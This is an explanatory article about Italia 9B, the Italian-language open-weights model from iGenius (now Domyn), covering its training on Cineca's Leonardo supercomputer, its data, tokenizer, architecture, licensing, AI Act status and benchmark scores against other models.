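# Italia 9B, the open Italian-language model from iGenius (now Domyn)

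## Why iGenius and Cineca set out to build an Italian model

Italia 9B is a language model of about nine billion parameters that the Milan company iGenius released in mid-2024. iGenius trained it from scratch, mostly on Italian text, on the Leonardo supercomputer in Bologna. It was an early attempt to give Italy its own language model, which anyone could download and use. iGenius, since renamed Domyn, now has some influence in Europe. Stanciuc's *Milan's Domyn raises over $1bn Europe's largest AI round, mostly in debt* (2026) puts its latest funding at about $1.1 billion, roughly 90% of it debt. According to Koha Jonë's *Uljan Sharka drejton projektin europian të inteligjencës artificiale* (2026), the European Commission chose the company in June 2026 to lead a consortium named EUROPA in the Frontier AI Grand Challenge.

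### Language models in brief

A language model is a program that calculates which token is likely to come next in a text. Tokens are short strings of characters, often only part of a word, that the model processes as single units. A separate component, the tokenizer, splits the text into tokens. To write an answer, the model picks a likely next token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Its context window is the largest number of tokens it can process at once.

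The calculation depends on the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. People usually measure a model's size by its parameter count, and nine billion was modest even in 2024. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion.

Training has two main stages. In pre-training, which takes most of the computing time, the model processes a huge amount of text and predicts each token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct next token more probable. The pre-trained model is good at continuing text but poor at doing what a user asks. In post-training, developers correct this by training the model further on instructions paired with good answers and teaching it to avoid answers they do not want. Most of a model's knowledge of a language, and of the country where people speak it, comes from pre-training.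 This is why people distinguish between a native Italian model, which its developers pre-train from scratch mainly on Italian text, and a foreign model later adapted to Italian.

A model has open weights if anyone can download its trained parameters, even if its training data and code are not public. Many companies call such models open source, but critics reserve that term for models whose data and code are also public. A sovereign model is one that a country or region builds to avoid depending on foreign suppliers for its AI. How well the term fits depends on which suppliers one counts, because Italian developers can train a model on Italian text and still use American chips.

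### iGenius before the model

Uljan Sharka founded iGenius in 2016, according to its own company profile. In *Uljan Sharka*, D'Ascenzo describes him as a self-taught programmer who was born in Albania in 1992, came to Italy at 16, got to know Apple there and spent 2012 to 2015 in Silicon Valley. When D'Ascenzo wrote, the company had raised just over 40 million euros.

iGenius's main product was Crystal, a program that lets employees ask questions of their company's databases in ordinary language. iGenius called it a "GPT for numbers". Sharka told VentureBeat in July 2023 that one layer of Crystal connects a customer's data sources and controls who can see what, a knowledge graph (a map of how the items in the data relate) sits on top of that layer, and the conversational part comes last. According to a sponsored article in VentureBeat, engineers at the energy company Enel used Crystal to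 combine financial figures with live data from power plants, for example to plan maintenance. Other customers included the bank Intesa Sanpaolo, the insurer Allianz, the insurance broker Aon and the shipbuilder Fincantieri. Banks and insurers have strict rules about where their data may go, and iGenius's *The power of enterprise AI, for everyone* names regulated industries as the market where the company wants to be a point of reference.

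A general-purpose Italian model was a surprising next step for iGenius. In the sponsored article, iGenius presented its "small and wide" language models as a more sustainable alternative to large ones, and Sharka told VentureBeat that Allianz and Enel had pushed the company to build models for one firm's domain and private data rather than for every possible use. Less than a year later, iGenius announced a foundational model, a general one that others can adapt to many tasks. Downloadable weights would still let Sharka's corporate customers cut their AI off from the rest of the network, as they wanted.

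### Cineca and Leonardo

Pre-training at this scale needs thousands of graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations in parallel. Cineca had them in Leonardo, the supercomputer it runs at the Tecnopolo, a former tobacco factory district in Bologna. Cineca is a non-profit consortium that in January 2024 had 118 public bodies as members, including 70 Italian universities and two ministries.

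Leonardo belongs not to Cineca but to the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, through which the European Union and its member states buy supercomputers together. Italy led the group of countries behind the project, which also included Austria, Greece, Hungary, Slovakia and Slovenia. *LEONARDO* (Turisini, Amati and Cestari, 2023), Cineca's own technical description, lists 3,456 computing nodes with four Nvidia A100 GPUs each, 13,824 in all. The chips are a custom version of the A100 with 124 processing units instead of the standard 108, and each has 64 gigabytes of memory.

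Published figures for the supercomputer's cost differ by a factor of two. EuroHPC JU (2020) gave a total budget of 120 million euros, half from European funds and half from the Italian research ministry. VLAIO's *New world-class European supercomputer inaugurated in Italy* (2022) gives the same total, but with the five partner countries sharing the second half. University of Bologna's *The European supercomputer is on its way to the Tecnopolo in Bologna* gives 240 million for 2019 to 2025, split equally between the Commission and the ministry. The higher figure probably includes years of running costs, though none of the three sources breaks its figures down.

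Leonardo's computing time is split the same way as its funding. Half goes to European users who apply through open, peer-reviewed calls, and companies can have up to 20% of that half.

When iGenius and Cineca signed their agreement, Leonardo was sixth in the TOP500, the half-yearly world ranking of supercomputers, with a measured speed of 238.7 petaflops (a petaflop is a million billion calculations a second), according to the list's *Highlights* (2023). It was second in Europe. *Exploring GPU-to-GPU Communication* (2024) places it seventh in the world in June 2024, when iGenius presented the model, and *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026) places it tenth in November 2025.

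### The agreement of 24 January 2024

iGenius (2024) announced the project from Rome and Milan under the name "Modello Italia". Cineca was to provide the computing infrastructure and iGenius was to develop the model. Neither partner stated in the announcement how many GPU-hours iGenius would receive, what it would pay for them, or whether they would come out of the Italian or the European share of the machine.

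iGenius and Cineca promised to train the model on "several trillion tokens" and release it under an open-source licence. They meant it for businesses and public administration, first in Italy and then in Europe, with healthcare, finance and national security as key areas. They also promised to comply with European rules such as the AI Act, which was not yet in force. Alessandra Poggiani, Cineca's director general, called it the first language model natively in Italian. Francesco Ubertini, Cineca's president, said an Italian start-up was entering the international arena with a "completely open" solution.

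The partners made their strongest claims about bias. They said they would use "qualitative and controlled data" so that the resulting AI would be "fair and unbiased", and they wrote of models free of inherent bias. No developer has met that standard, and the partners named no test for whether Modello Italia had. Careful selection of sources can remove much abusive or slanted text, but it cannot settle whose view of Italian society is neutral, and an archive of newspapers or public documents has its own slants.

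Cineca's reasons for taking part went beyond this one model. Sanzio Bassini, who headed its supercomputing department, explained them at a round table during the Ital-IA 2024 conference in Naples. *Tavola Rotonda*, from the Italian university computer science consortium CINI, summarises the discussion. Cineca had begun working with start-ups on open-source language models, text-only and multimodal, to be trained on its systems. The main purpose was to support research and innovation and to help public administrations get value out of their data. Bassini said that nearly 40% of recent research projects already used AI methods, although few of the scientists involved would have called themselves AI researchers. Cineca was also preparing a catalogue of public data from bodies such as the statistics office Istat and the Bank of Italy, partly as material for language models. Bassini named the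 French company Mistral as a beneficiary and said that 80% of its training had run on Cineca's machines. The summary does not name iGenius, but the company fits its description of the start-ups.

### The case for a native model

Supporters of a native model started from the fact that the best-known models of 2023 and 2024 had learned mostly from English text. Longo, in *Artificial intelligence, the Italian ChatGpt debuts*, passed on the claim that such models do "continuous translation work" when they handle another language. That description is loose, since there is no separate translation step, but a tokenizer fitted to English does tend to cut Italian words into more pieces. The same sentence then uses more tokens, takes more computation to process and fills more of the context window.

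The cultural argument is vaguer. Caffo, in *Italy, Europe and the rest of the world on the hunt*, complained of "linguistic flattening", in which chatbots produce bulleted lists and short, repetitive sentences, and translation then removes any remaining national character. Sharka argued more broadly in the January announcement that language models would spread knowledge to everyone only if every country and every language had a place in them. There was little measurement to support either claim at the time. In April 2024, Sapienza University of Rome's *Natural Language Processing* (2024), about the university's Minerva project, still listed tests of how well models respect the nuances of Italian among the things its researchers planned to create.

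Another motive was to avoid depending on models owned by others. Roberto Navigli, the Sapienza professor who chaired the CINI round table, granted that existing models worked well but warned that their owners could change the licence or restrict access, and he wanted Italy to have the skills to build and run its own. Sharka told D'Ascenzo that "control of information is absolute power" and that a few suppliers should not hold it. At the launch, iGenius and Cineca also made the economic argument that a country using only foreign products would merely consume a technology likely to reach every sector from factories to hospitals. The government agreed, at least in principle. Longo, in *Ecco Italia, a large language AI model like Gpt, all Italian*, described Italy as looking for a "national champion" when France and Germany already had theirs.

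Not all of these arguments are reasons to pre-train a model from scratch. Vincenzo Masucci of Expert.ai, an Italian language-technology company, told the same round table that the company had built its own model on Mistral's Mixtral to solve its privacy problems. He still saw a significant advantage in models pre-trained for Italian. Adapting a foreign model is much cheaper, and if a company already has the weights on its own servers under a permanent licence, a later change of terms affects only the next version. Adaptation does not address Navigli's worry about skills, and it keeps the original tokenizer unless the developer replaces it.

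Claudio Stamile of Fastweb, a telecoms company that was preparing its own model, disagreed that having a language model was crucial in itself. Stamile argued that Italy needed an ecosystem of universities, companies and students around such models, and should give its young researchers reasons to stay.

### Doubts before the release

Some of the sharpest scepticism came before the agreement, in *AI/LLM a trazione europea*, a message that the Pisa computer scientist Giuseppe Attardi (2023) sent to a mailing list hosted by the Politecnico di Torino in the last days of December 2023. Attardi noted that Mistral had received a first investment of 120 million to develop AI systems, while the Italian government had spent 120 million on Leonardo, on top of the Commission's 120 million. He asked which had been the shrewder decision. He added that Leonardo was simply a commercial product of the French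 company Atos. In consultations with Italy's ministry of economic development at the time, he recalled, he had suggested that Cineca try to design a computer architecture dedicated to AI.

The comparison is a little unfair to Leonardo. A supercomputer also serves climate scientists and drug researchers, and by EuroHPC's figures Italy's share of the purchase was nearer 60 million. Mistral's success also depended partly on Leonardo. Damiano Verzulli, who had opened the discussion, was pleased to learn that the machine had helped produce a leading European model, but wondered why the French had managed this and the Italians had not. His question is a stronger criticism than the cost comparison, because Italy evidently had the hardware but, at the end of 2023, no company ready to use it in this way.

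Attardi doubted the computing budget as well. To get to bigger models than Mistral's, he estimated, someone would have to dedicate the whole of Leonardo to one model for about a month, and pay for the electricity. For a model of nine billion parameters the burden is far lighter. A common rule of thumb puts the work of training at six operations per parameter per token, so with three trillion tokens (one reading of "several"):

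6 × (9 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.6 × 10²³ operations

Turisini and colleagues report a peak of 358 trillion operations a second for each of Leonardo's GPUs in 16-bit arithmetic, the usual kind for training. If the chips sustain 40% of that, a fair assumption for a well-run job, training takes about 314,000 GPU-hours, or roughly 13 days on a thousand GPUs and a single day on all of them. Failed runs and experiments would add to that total, but once Cineca had provided access, computing time was not the obstacle to training a model this size.

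Attardi himself proposed pooling French, German and Italian efforts in something like a CERN for AI. Guido Vetere replied that open models such as Mistral's were much smaller than GPT-4 but did very well at certain tasks while using little power. This was one of the best arguments made at the time for a small model.

After the announcement, doubts shifted to whether iGenius could deliver the model. *Italians Do It Better (?)*, in the newsletter Make It Digital, supported the idea of an open Italian model. It reported a plan to publish the model under the permissive MIT licence by the summer of 2024, with filters to keep protected works out of the training data. But it called for proof of reliability in practice, and expressed doubt that projects of this kind could last without backing from the technology giants they set out to challenge. Mistral had just raised another 385 million dollars,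 while iGenius had raised little more than a tenth of that in total, according to D'Ascenzo's figure.

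## How Italia 9B was trained and what was released in 2024

### The release dates

iGenius put the model out in two steps. The launch announcement, iGenius's *Introducing Italia* (2024), has the date 6 June 2024 and offered the download to anyone who filled in a form. The model card, iGenius's *Italia 9B* (2024), gives 4 July as the release date. A model card is the description that developers attach to a model on a sharing site, in this case Hugging Face. The download was live well before July, because a user called leafspark, in *Italia-9B*, put a copy of the release files on Hugging Face on 7 June. The July date probably marks iGenius's own upload there, under the name Italia-9B-Instruct-v0.1.

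Both releases seem to contain the same model, or nearly. Longo already gave the version number as 0.1 at the June launch. The June download also included a script for running the model, which is available in leafspark's copy on Hugging Face. The script separates the parts of a conversation with the same markers as the July card, including a mismatched pair of brackets around one of them. Since the script is written for conversations, the June version had evidently been through post-training. iGenius does not appear to have released the weights from before post-training, which many developers prefer as a starting point for their own versions.

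### The training data

iGenius listed three kinds of training text: public sources, synthetic data (text that another AI model generates) and specialised content from commercial partners. It gave no proportions and named no individual source. Caffo mentioned Wikipedia, books, journal articles and source code. In January, according to Make It Digital, Sharka had told Wired that the datasets would carry open licences. The partners' content probably did not.

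The amount of training text is also uncertain. iGenius wrote of "trillions of tokens", but the only figure on record is lower. Sharka spoke of a trillion words at a festival in Trento on 7 June, according to FBK Magazine's *Trento tre volte OPEN* (2024), and Caffo reported slightly more than that. A tokenizer fitted to Italian produces perhaps 1.4 tokens per word, so a trillion words would be about 1.4 trillion tokens. If Sharka was using "words" loosely to mean tokens, the total was about a trillion tokens.

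The Sapienza researchers behind Minerva gave more exact figures for their training data. *Language, Language Models, and What We're Talking About* (2026) lists 1.14 trillion tokens of Italian, the same amount of English and 200 billion of code. If the estimate of 1.4 trillion is right, Italia 9B was trained on slightly more Italian than Minerva and far less other data.

iGenius contradicted itself about the languages. In the model card it described Italia 9B as trained "exclusively in Italian, without translations from English", and in the next paragraph it put the Italian share at "more than 90%", with English making up the rest. The percentage is more credible, being more specific, and Longo reported the same figure from the launch. iGenius added that the English portion made the model "fully proficient" in English, but every test result in the card is for Italian.

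The synthetic data is another reason to doubt how native the model was. iGenius did not name the model that generated it. The strongest text generators of the time were trained mostly on English, so their Italian could contain the English patterns that a native model was supposed to avoid.

Press accounts also differ from the company's on whether a newspaper archive was used in training. Editoriale Nazionale, part of the Monrif publishing group, had agreed to open its historical archive to iGenius. Longo wrote that the company had been able to use it, and Make It Digital's *#MID043* counted it as part of the training data. But iGenius wrote in the announcement that it planned to include the archive in future versions. The company would have known and had no reason to play down a partnership it was advertising, so the first version was almost certainly trained without the archive.

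Before training, iGenius ran the text through filters written for Italian, which removed "sensitive, explicit, and highly biased content". Longo also mentioned filters for copyright. iGenius credited the filters and its data cleaning with reducing bias and limiting hallucinations, which are false statements a model makes with apparent confidence. It did not publish the filter rules, the share of text they removed, or a comparison with a model trained on unfiltered text. The claim about hallucinations is weaker than the one about bias, because deleting abusive pages does little to stop a model from inventing facts such as the date of a treaty. The pre-training text ended in December 2023, so the model had no information about later events unless a user supplied it.

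### The tokenizer and the context window

iGenius built its own tokenizer with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. The context window was 4,096 tokens, or roughly 2,900 Italian words at 1.4 tokens each, and the user's question and the model's answer had to share it. Meta's Llama 3, released that April, could take in 8,192 tokens. For a bank or a ministry, the customers iGenius had in mind, many ordinary documents would have been too long.

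iGenius replied that its tokenizer handled Italian so efficiently that it was "equivalent to a 60% increase in its context window". The 4,096-token window would then hold as much Italian as about 6,550 tokens with the tokenizer used for comparison, and the same text would need 37.5% fewer tokens. But iGenius did not name that other tokenizer, and the figure means little without it.

*Optimizing LLMs for Italian* (2025) compares tokenizers by fertility, the average number of tokens they produce per word, on Italian web text and Wikipedia. Minerva's tokenizer, which has 32,768 tokens for Italian and English, improved on Mistral 7B's by 25% on average and on Llama 3.1's by up to 16%. If those gains are reductions in tokens, Minerva fits about a third more Italian than Mistral into the same context window, and at most a fifth more than Llama 3.1. iGenius's tokenizer had a larger vocabulary, nearly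 all of which could go to Italian, so it may have done better than Minerva's. A 60% advantage over Mistral or Llama 3.1 would still be surprising, but it is plausible against an older tokenizer made almost entirely for English. Anyone can check this, because the tokenizer is included in the download.

### The architecture

Italia 9B is a Transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all language models of the period. iGenius built it with LitGPT, an open code library from Lightning AI. LitGPT's format does not work directly with Hugging Face's standard software, so Sapienza NLP, the group behind Minerva, converted the weights and published them as *modello-italia-9b*. The converted files are labeled GPT-NeoX, after a 2022 design from the research group EleutherAI. Hugging Face's *Model Card for Modello Italia 9B INT4 group-size 128 cpu-optimized*, which accompanies a compressed version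 for ordinary processors, also lists GPT-NeoX as the architecture's basis.

According to the configuration file from Sapienza NLP, the network turns each token into a list of 5,120 numbers and passes the list through 34 layers. In each layer, 32 attention heads pull in relevant information from earlier tokens, while a second component expands the list to 12,800 numbers, transforms it and shrinks it back to 5,120. Both work on the same input in parallel, whereas many other Transformers run them one after the other. After the last layer, the network calculates a score for every token in the vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

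These dimensions also give the exact size. Attention needs four square tables of 5,120 by 5,120 numbers in each layer, and the second component needs two of 5,120 by 12,800. The tables that convert tokens to numbers at the start and back to scores at the end have 50,176 rows each, the vocabulary with some padding:

34 × (4 × 5,120² + 2 × 5,120 × 12,800) + 2 × 50,176 × 5,120 ≈ 8.5 × 10⁹

The nine billion in the name is rounded up from 8.5 billion parameters. Sapienza NLP's *modello-italia-9b-bf16* stores each parameter in two bytes and takes up about 17 gigabytes, which matches that count. It fits on a single good graphics card.

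### How much computing it took

The rule of six operations per parameter per token gives, for every trillion tokens,

C = 6 × (9 × 10⁹) × 10¹² = 5.4 × 10²² operations

Training on 1 trillion tokens would have taken about 125,000 GPU-hours, or five days on a thousand of Leonardo's GPUs, if each managed 120 trillion useful operations a second, a cautious third of its peak. Training on 1.4 trillion tokens would have taken 7.6 × 10²² operations and 175,000 GPU-hours. These are estimates, because iGenius published neither the token count nor the computing time. Meta published both for Llama 3, whose smallest version has eight billion parameters and was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens. By these estimates, Italia 9B used perhaps a tenth of the computing used for that model, its nearest American equivalent in size.

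### Post-training

iGenius used two methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to predict good answers to sample requests by the same mechanism as in pre-training, but from far fewer and better chosen examples. This teaches the model what a good answer looks like, but not why one passable answer is better than another.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Stanford researchers introduced in 2023, supplies the comparison. Each training example consists of a request and two answers, one of which a person or another model has marked as better. Training then minimises

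loss = −log σ( β × [ log(p(better) / p₀(better)) − log(p(worse) / p₀(worse)) ] )

Here p is the probability the model currently gives an answer, and p₀ is the probability from a frozen copy made before this stage began. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. At the start, p equals p₀ and the bracket is zero. The loss falls as the better answer gains probability relative to the worse one. A higher β keeps the model closer to the frozen copy, so that it can still write normal Italian while it learns to refuse a request for a phishing email.

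The older method required developers to train a second model to grade answers and then run reinforcement learning against its grades. DPO requires neither step, which suits a small company. In a June 2024 discussion on the Nexa mailing list, *una "gemma" da Google*, Guido Vetere named DPO among the alignment techniques feasible with public resources, but thought Google's private methods were visibly much better. With DPO, quality depends mostly on the pairs of answers. iGenius did not disclose how many pairs it used, where they came from or who judged them.

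### "100% open-source"

iGenius launched the model as "100% open-source". The MIT licence is certainly generous. Anyone may use, change and sell the model, provided they keep the copyright notice and the licence text, and iGenius accepts no liability. Users need not share their changes, so an insurer could train the model further on confidential claims and keep the result to itself. Meta's licence for Llama 3 was more restrictive, with a list of banned uses and a special condition for companies with more than 700 million monthly users.

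The download form barely limited this freedom, because the licence allowed anyone who had the files to pass them on, as leafspark did a day after the launch. iGenius also used the launch to introduce Unicorn, a new business line that would build customised AI for companies and public bodies. A list of people who had requested the model was presumably useful to its sales staff.

A more serious complication was that iGenius issued separate terms and conditions alongside the open licence. Its readme, *Modello Italia inference script and model* (2024), puts the release under the MIT licence, with some borrowed code under the similar Apache licence. Sapienza NLP labelled its conversion MIT and stored the terms in the same folder. The person behind another conversion, Hugging Face's *Modello Italia 9B*, wrote "License: MIT(?)" and linked to the terms. The doubt was reasonable because the MIT licence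 permits any lawful use, so extra conditions would either contradict it or have no force, and a company's lawyers would want to know which. NVIDIA's *italia 10b instruct 16k* describes a later model, Italia 10B, as for research and development only unless users accept other terms. For its 2025 model, Domyn Small, iGenius removed the ambiguity by naming the model itself in the MIT grant, as Domyn (2025) shows.

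iGenius released the weights, the tokenizer, the code that defines the network and the script for running it. The file list from leafspark contains no training code or data. For further detail, iGenius's model card refers readers to the launch post, not to a technical report.

Italian computer scientists debated that same month whether such a package should be called "open source". Their discussion, on the Nexa list hosted by the Politecnico di Torino, was about Google's Gemma 2, but the arguments apply equally to Italia 9B. Vetere called Gemma "open" in Hugging Face's sense, meaning that people can download it and know its architecture. Giacomo Tesio asked since when an opaque binary was open merely because people could download it. He compared the weights to a compiled program and said the source code is the training data plus every processing step, complete enough for someone else to repeat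 the training.

Another participant, Antonio, asked what anyone would do with the data. Tesio answered that they could look for selection bias, the opinions that a company builds into a model through its choice of texts. This matters for Italia 9B because iGenius and Cineca had promised a fair and unbiased model. Without the data, outsiders can only test the model's answers and guess at the causes. Antonio also gave an example of partial disclosure. IBM had listed 20 datasets for its Granite model and reported that processing cut the collection from 6.48 terabytes to 2.07. iGenius could have published the same kind of information without releasing the texts.

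Italia 9B does not meet the definition of open-source AI published in October 2024 by the Open Source Initiative, which also maintains the standard definition for software. The AI definition does not require developers to release all their data, but it does require the training code and a description of the data detailed enough for a skilled person to build an equivalent system. Critics on Nexa's list thought even this was too lax, since a model trained on inaccessible data could pass. Nexa (2024) wrote that December that data and training processes often stay opaque even when the software licence is open, and Italia 9B was an ordinary case of this problem. It is accurately described as an open-weights model under a permissive licence, and a release of that kind was already valuable in June 2024.

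### The AI Act

iGenius also described the model as "in compliance with European AI regulations such as the AI Act". At the time there was nothing to comply with. EU governments had given the Act final approval in May, but it entered into force only on 1 August 2024, eight weeks after the launch. Longo repeated the claim while noting that the Act was not yet fully in force. The duties for general-purpose models, those that can do many different tasks, began on 2 August 2025. Developers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027.

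It is unclear whether those duties will cover Italia 9B. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set an indicative threshold of 10²³ training operations, above which a model that generates text counts as general-purpose. Italia 9B would reach that threshold at about 1.9 trillion training tokens. The model falls below it if Sharka's figure of a trillion words is right, and probably above it if iGenius's "trillions" is right. The Act sets a higher threshold of 10²⁵ operations for presuming that a model poses systemic risk. Even with three trillion tokens, Italia 9B would reach less than 2% of that.

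If the model counts as general-purpose, the Act would exempt iGenius from writing technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model, provided the model is free and open-source and its weights, architecture and usage information are public. The MIT licence would help iGenius qualify, but any restrictions in the separate terms could hurt its case. Even exempt developers must have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the training content. iGenius mentioned copyright filters, but the three broad categories of data it named fall well short of such a summary.

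Customers could easily have overestimated what the claim covered. The Act regulates uses as well as models, and it classes scoring people's creditworthiness, for example, as high-risk. A bank that built a credit-scoring system on Italia 9B would itself have to meet the requirements for high-risk systems, whatever the model's own status.

### Safety measures and disclaimers

iGenius relied on the data filters and on post-training for safety. Its card also lists purposes for which people should not use the model: breaking the law, violating privacy, phishing, fraud and cyberattacks, misinformation, discrimination and, last, coding. The final item is a different kind of thing from the others, an admission that the model was not good at programming rather than a ban on misuse. It sits awkwardly with the card's own example of a conversation, in which the user asks for a Python function that generates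 random numbers, and with Caffo's report that the training data included source code.

The card has no results from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model produce harmful answers. iGenius wrote only that its testing had not covered every scenario, that the model might give inaccurate, biased or objectionable answers, and that developers should run their own safety tests. In separate terms, quoted in the card for the compressed version, the company said the tests had been in Italian. Neither document shows how the model would respond to a dangerous request in English, the other language it was trained on.

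Most of this wording comes from Meta. The Llama 3 card makes the same statements in the same order: the core values, the wish to serve everyone, the risks of a new technology, and the outputs that nobody can predict. Meta wrote that its testing had been in English, and iGenius changed the language. Both cards describe "a static model trained on an offline dataset". iGenius advertised the model as free of translations from English, but its terms contain a translation error. Where Meta promised to address users without unnecessary judgement or "normativity", iGenius's Italian has "normative", which means regulations.

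iGenius reused the disclaimers from Meta's model card, a common practice that doesn't make the warnings any less true. Meta's card also described red-teaming exercises and separate assessments of cyberattacks, child safety, and chemical and biological weapons. iGenius published no comparable tests, although it recommended Italia 9B for "the most critical use cases in the enterprise world".

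## How Italia 9B was received and how it scored, 2024 to 2025

### The first reactions

The Italian business press welcomed the model. Longo called it a "declared and promising" national champion and thought its nine billion parameters were a good sign for its quality. Il Sole 24 Ore placed it among the national chatbots that many countries were building, and said Italy was neither the first nor the last to have one. Neither article included independent test results. Longo wrote that trials and adoption by companies and public bodies in the following weeks would show whether Italia was a good start.

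The computer scientists on the Nexa list were more critical. Antonio said he had already criticised the model fairly harshly on a website. Guido Vetere complained that many people had publicly backed Modello Italia, and he did not expect Wired to run any interviews about its poor results.

### iGenius's own scores

iGenius published nine figures in the model card, all from Italian versions of well-known tests. The table sets eight of them beside the score that guessing would give.

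| Test | Task | Italia 9B | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| XCOPA | Choose the likelier cause or effect from two | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| HellaSwag | Choose the sensible continuation from four | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| Belebele | Answer a question about a short passage | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| ARC | Answer school science questions | 0.43 | about 0.25 |
| MMLU | Answer exam questions from 57 subjects | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| LAMBADA | Supply the last word of a passage | 0.43 | near 0 |
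| TruthfulQA, one true answer | Choose it from among tempting false ones | 0.30 | about 0.2 |
| TruthfulQA, several true answers | Give them most of the probability | 0.42 | a little under 0.5 |

The ninth figure is a perplexity of 40.6 on LAMBADA. This means the model's uncertainty about the missing word averaged about the same as choosing among 41 equally likely words.

The company described these results as "nearly state-of-the-art" for a model of this size, but gave no other model's scores. *EuroLLM-9B* (2025), the technical report on a European model with nine billion parameters, has figures for the same kind of tests in Italian. On MMLU, Google's Gemma 2 9B scored 68.25% and EuroLLM 57.35%, against 42% for Italia 9B. The gap is wider than it looks, because a model gets a quarter of the answers right without knowing anything. If each model guessed whenever it did not know, the share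 of answers that Italia 9B knew was

(0.42 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) ≈ 23%

The same calculation gives 43% for EuroLLM and 58% for Gemma. EuroLLM came out months after iGenius published the card in July 2024, but Gemma 2 was already available then.

iGenius argued that such tests were unfair to a native model. Their questions come from American and British culture, which Italian training text hardly covers, and the company said it was working with Italian institutions on a better test. This is a reasonable objection to MMLU, which includes questions on American law and history. It does much less to explain the result on Belebele, where the answer to each question is in the passage that comes with it. Italia 9B got 46% there.

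### The school-test ranking

Mercorio, Mezzanzanica and colleagues (2024), from the University of Milano-Bicocca, had already adapted tests from INVALSI, the institute that runs Italy's national school tests, for language models in *Disce aut Deficere*. They invited developers to submit their models and kept a public ranking. In later slides, also titled *Disce aut deficere*, Mercorio, Mezzanzanica and colleagues (2025) explained that people had no evidence on which to choose a model for a particular job, and that the government seemed to regard an Italian model as a strategic priority.

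On 15 July 2024, eleven days after Italia 9B was released on Hugging Face, Vetere (2024) described a ranking of language models on the INVALSI tests in a post to the Nexa mailing list, *i language model alle prove INVALSI*. Gemma 2 led the small open models, Italian adaptations of Llama 3 did fairly well, and the "very Italian" models were at the bottom. Vetere wrote that Modello Italia had been there too and now seemed to have been withdrawn.

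The Bicocca team had tested an adapted copy of Italia 9B instead of iGenius's own files. In the Hugging Face discussion *iGeniusAI Italia model original checkpoint*, edobobo pointed out that the original was available. The team answered that it had used the copy because it came out earlier, and promised to rerun the test on the original. The rerun may be why the entry disappeared from the ranking, since the model itself stayed online. Vetere did not give the model's score, and the team closed the discussion without posting a new one.

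The complaint was fair, because a careless conversion can damage a model, but the conversion was probably not the main reason for the poor ranking. The following year, the same team ran a different test on the original files, and Italia 9B finished second from last.

### The argument over training in one language

Vetere joked about lies, damned lies and benchmarks, but noted that multilingual models from Meta, DeepMind and Mistral scored twice as high in Italian as the "autarkic" Italian models, and argued that this must mean something. Giacomo Tesio replied that it only meant those companies had put thousands of quizzes and multiple-choice tests into their training data. He thought the Italian researchers had not optimised for such tests because they were not mainly trying to impress people who do not know how a language model works.

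Tesio's explanation is plausible for famous English tests. It is weaker for Italian school exams, because Italia 9B's vast collection of Italian training text was at least as likely to include them as other models' training data.

Antonio objected that the models in the ranking were not comparable, because some had been through post-training and others had not, and their sizes ranged from 3 billion to 405 billion parameters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 92.2 points, and Minerva-3B, a model without post-training, scored 4.9. Minerva's score probably reflects the format of its answers more than its knowledge, since guessing should earn more on any multiple-choice question. Antonio bet that the gap would shrink if someone trained Minerva on a few hundred thousand good prompts, which would take about a hundred GPU-days. Vetere accepted that size and post-training mattered, but noted that even the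 Italian models with post-training were firmly at the bottom.

They also disagreed about whether Italy had enough text. Vetere thought nobody knew how to build a 70-billion-parameter model from legitimate Italian sources alone. Antonio answered that Italian is only the 23rd most spoken language in the world but the eighth most common in Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, and listed several ready-made collections. Vetere replied that OSCAR had about 230 gigabytes of unfiltered Italian, Paisà barely one, and Wikisource a few gigabytes of rather old writing. Vetere added that the public administration had the 300 gigabytes a model would need, but someone would have to get its offices to cooperate.

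Both underestimated how much Italian text was available. At roughly six bytes a word, 230 gigabytes is fewer than 40 billion words, and the Sapienza group trained the larger Minerva on about twenty times as much Italian.

Vetere still saw no technical advantage in using a single language. Antonio suggested one based on the vocabulary. In his example, if a model has 1,000 tokens and 900 belong to other scripts, such as Cyrillic or Chinese, only 10,000 of the 1,000,000 calculations in a table of all possible pairs are useful for Italian. An Italian-only model, he argued, would need less data and a smaller vocabulary, and would run much faster.

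The actual saving is far smaller than that, because a Transformer does not calculate over all pairs of tokens in its vocabulary. Vocabulary size matters mainly at the last step, when the network scores every token. In Italia 9B, the table for that step holds about 257 million numbers, or 3% of the model. A vocabulary five times as large would add about 12% to the work per token. A more efficient tokenizer is a better argument for a native model, but it affects speed and cost, not the model's knowledge.

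### ITALIC: 10,000 questions from public examinations

*ITALIC* (Seveso, Potertì and colleagues, 2025) supplied the comparison that the Nexa debate lacked. The group overlaps with the INVALSI team, and this time it used iGenius's original files and only post-trained models. It started with 2.1 million questions set between 2008 and 2024 in recruitment exams for police forces, the army, schools, hospitals and ministries. It kept only the sections on culture and language, then had three language models judge whether each question concerned Italian culture and had an answer that would stay true over time. It dropped any question that one of the models rejected. An algorithm then picked 10,000 questions that differed from one another as much as possible.

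Each of the 17 models had to give the letter of the right answer. The researchers ran the test once without examples and once with five solved questions in the prompt. Most questions have four options, so guessing gives about 25%. The overall scores below are the researchers' own, and the culture and language columns are averages of their results by subject, weighted by the number of questions.

| Model | Culture, no examples | Language, no examples | Overall, no examples | Overall, five examples |
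|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8b-Ita | 73.0 | 66.8 | 70.5 | 71.6 |
| Velvet-14B | 72.7 | 58.7 | 67.0 | 68.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.3 | 60.6 | 66.4 | 68.6 |
| Italia 9B | 56.9 | 41.1 | 50.5 | 51.3 |
| Minerva-7B | 46.6 | 34.1 | 41.6 | 45.3 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest, with 92.4% when given no examples, but a model of that class is of little use for judging Italia 9B. Llama 3.1 8B, a fairer comparison, scored 16 points higher than Italia 9B even though it was slightly smaller and Meta had built it for many languages. Italia 9B scored 9 points higher than Minerva.

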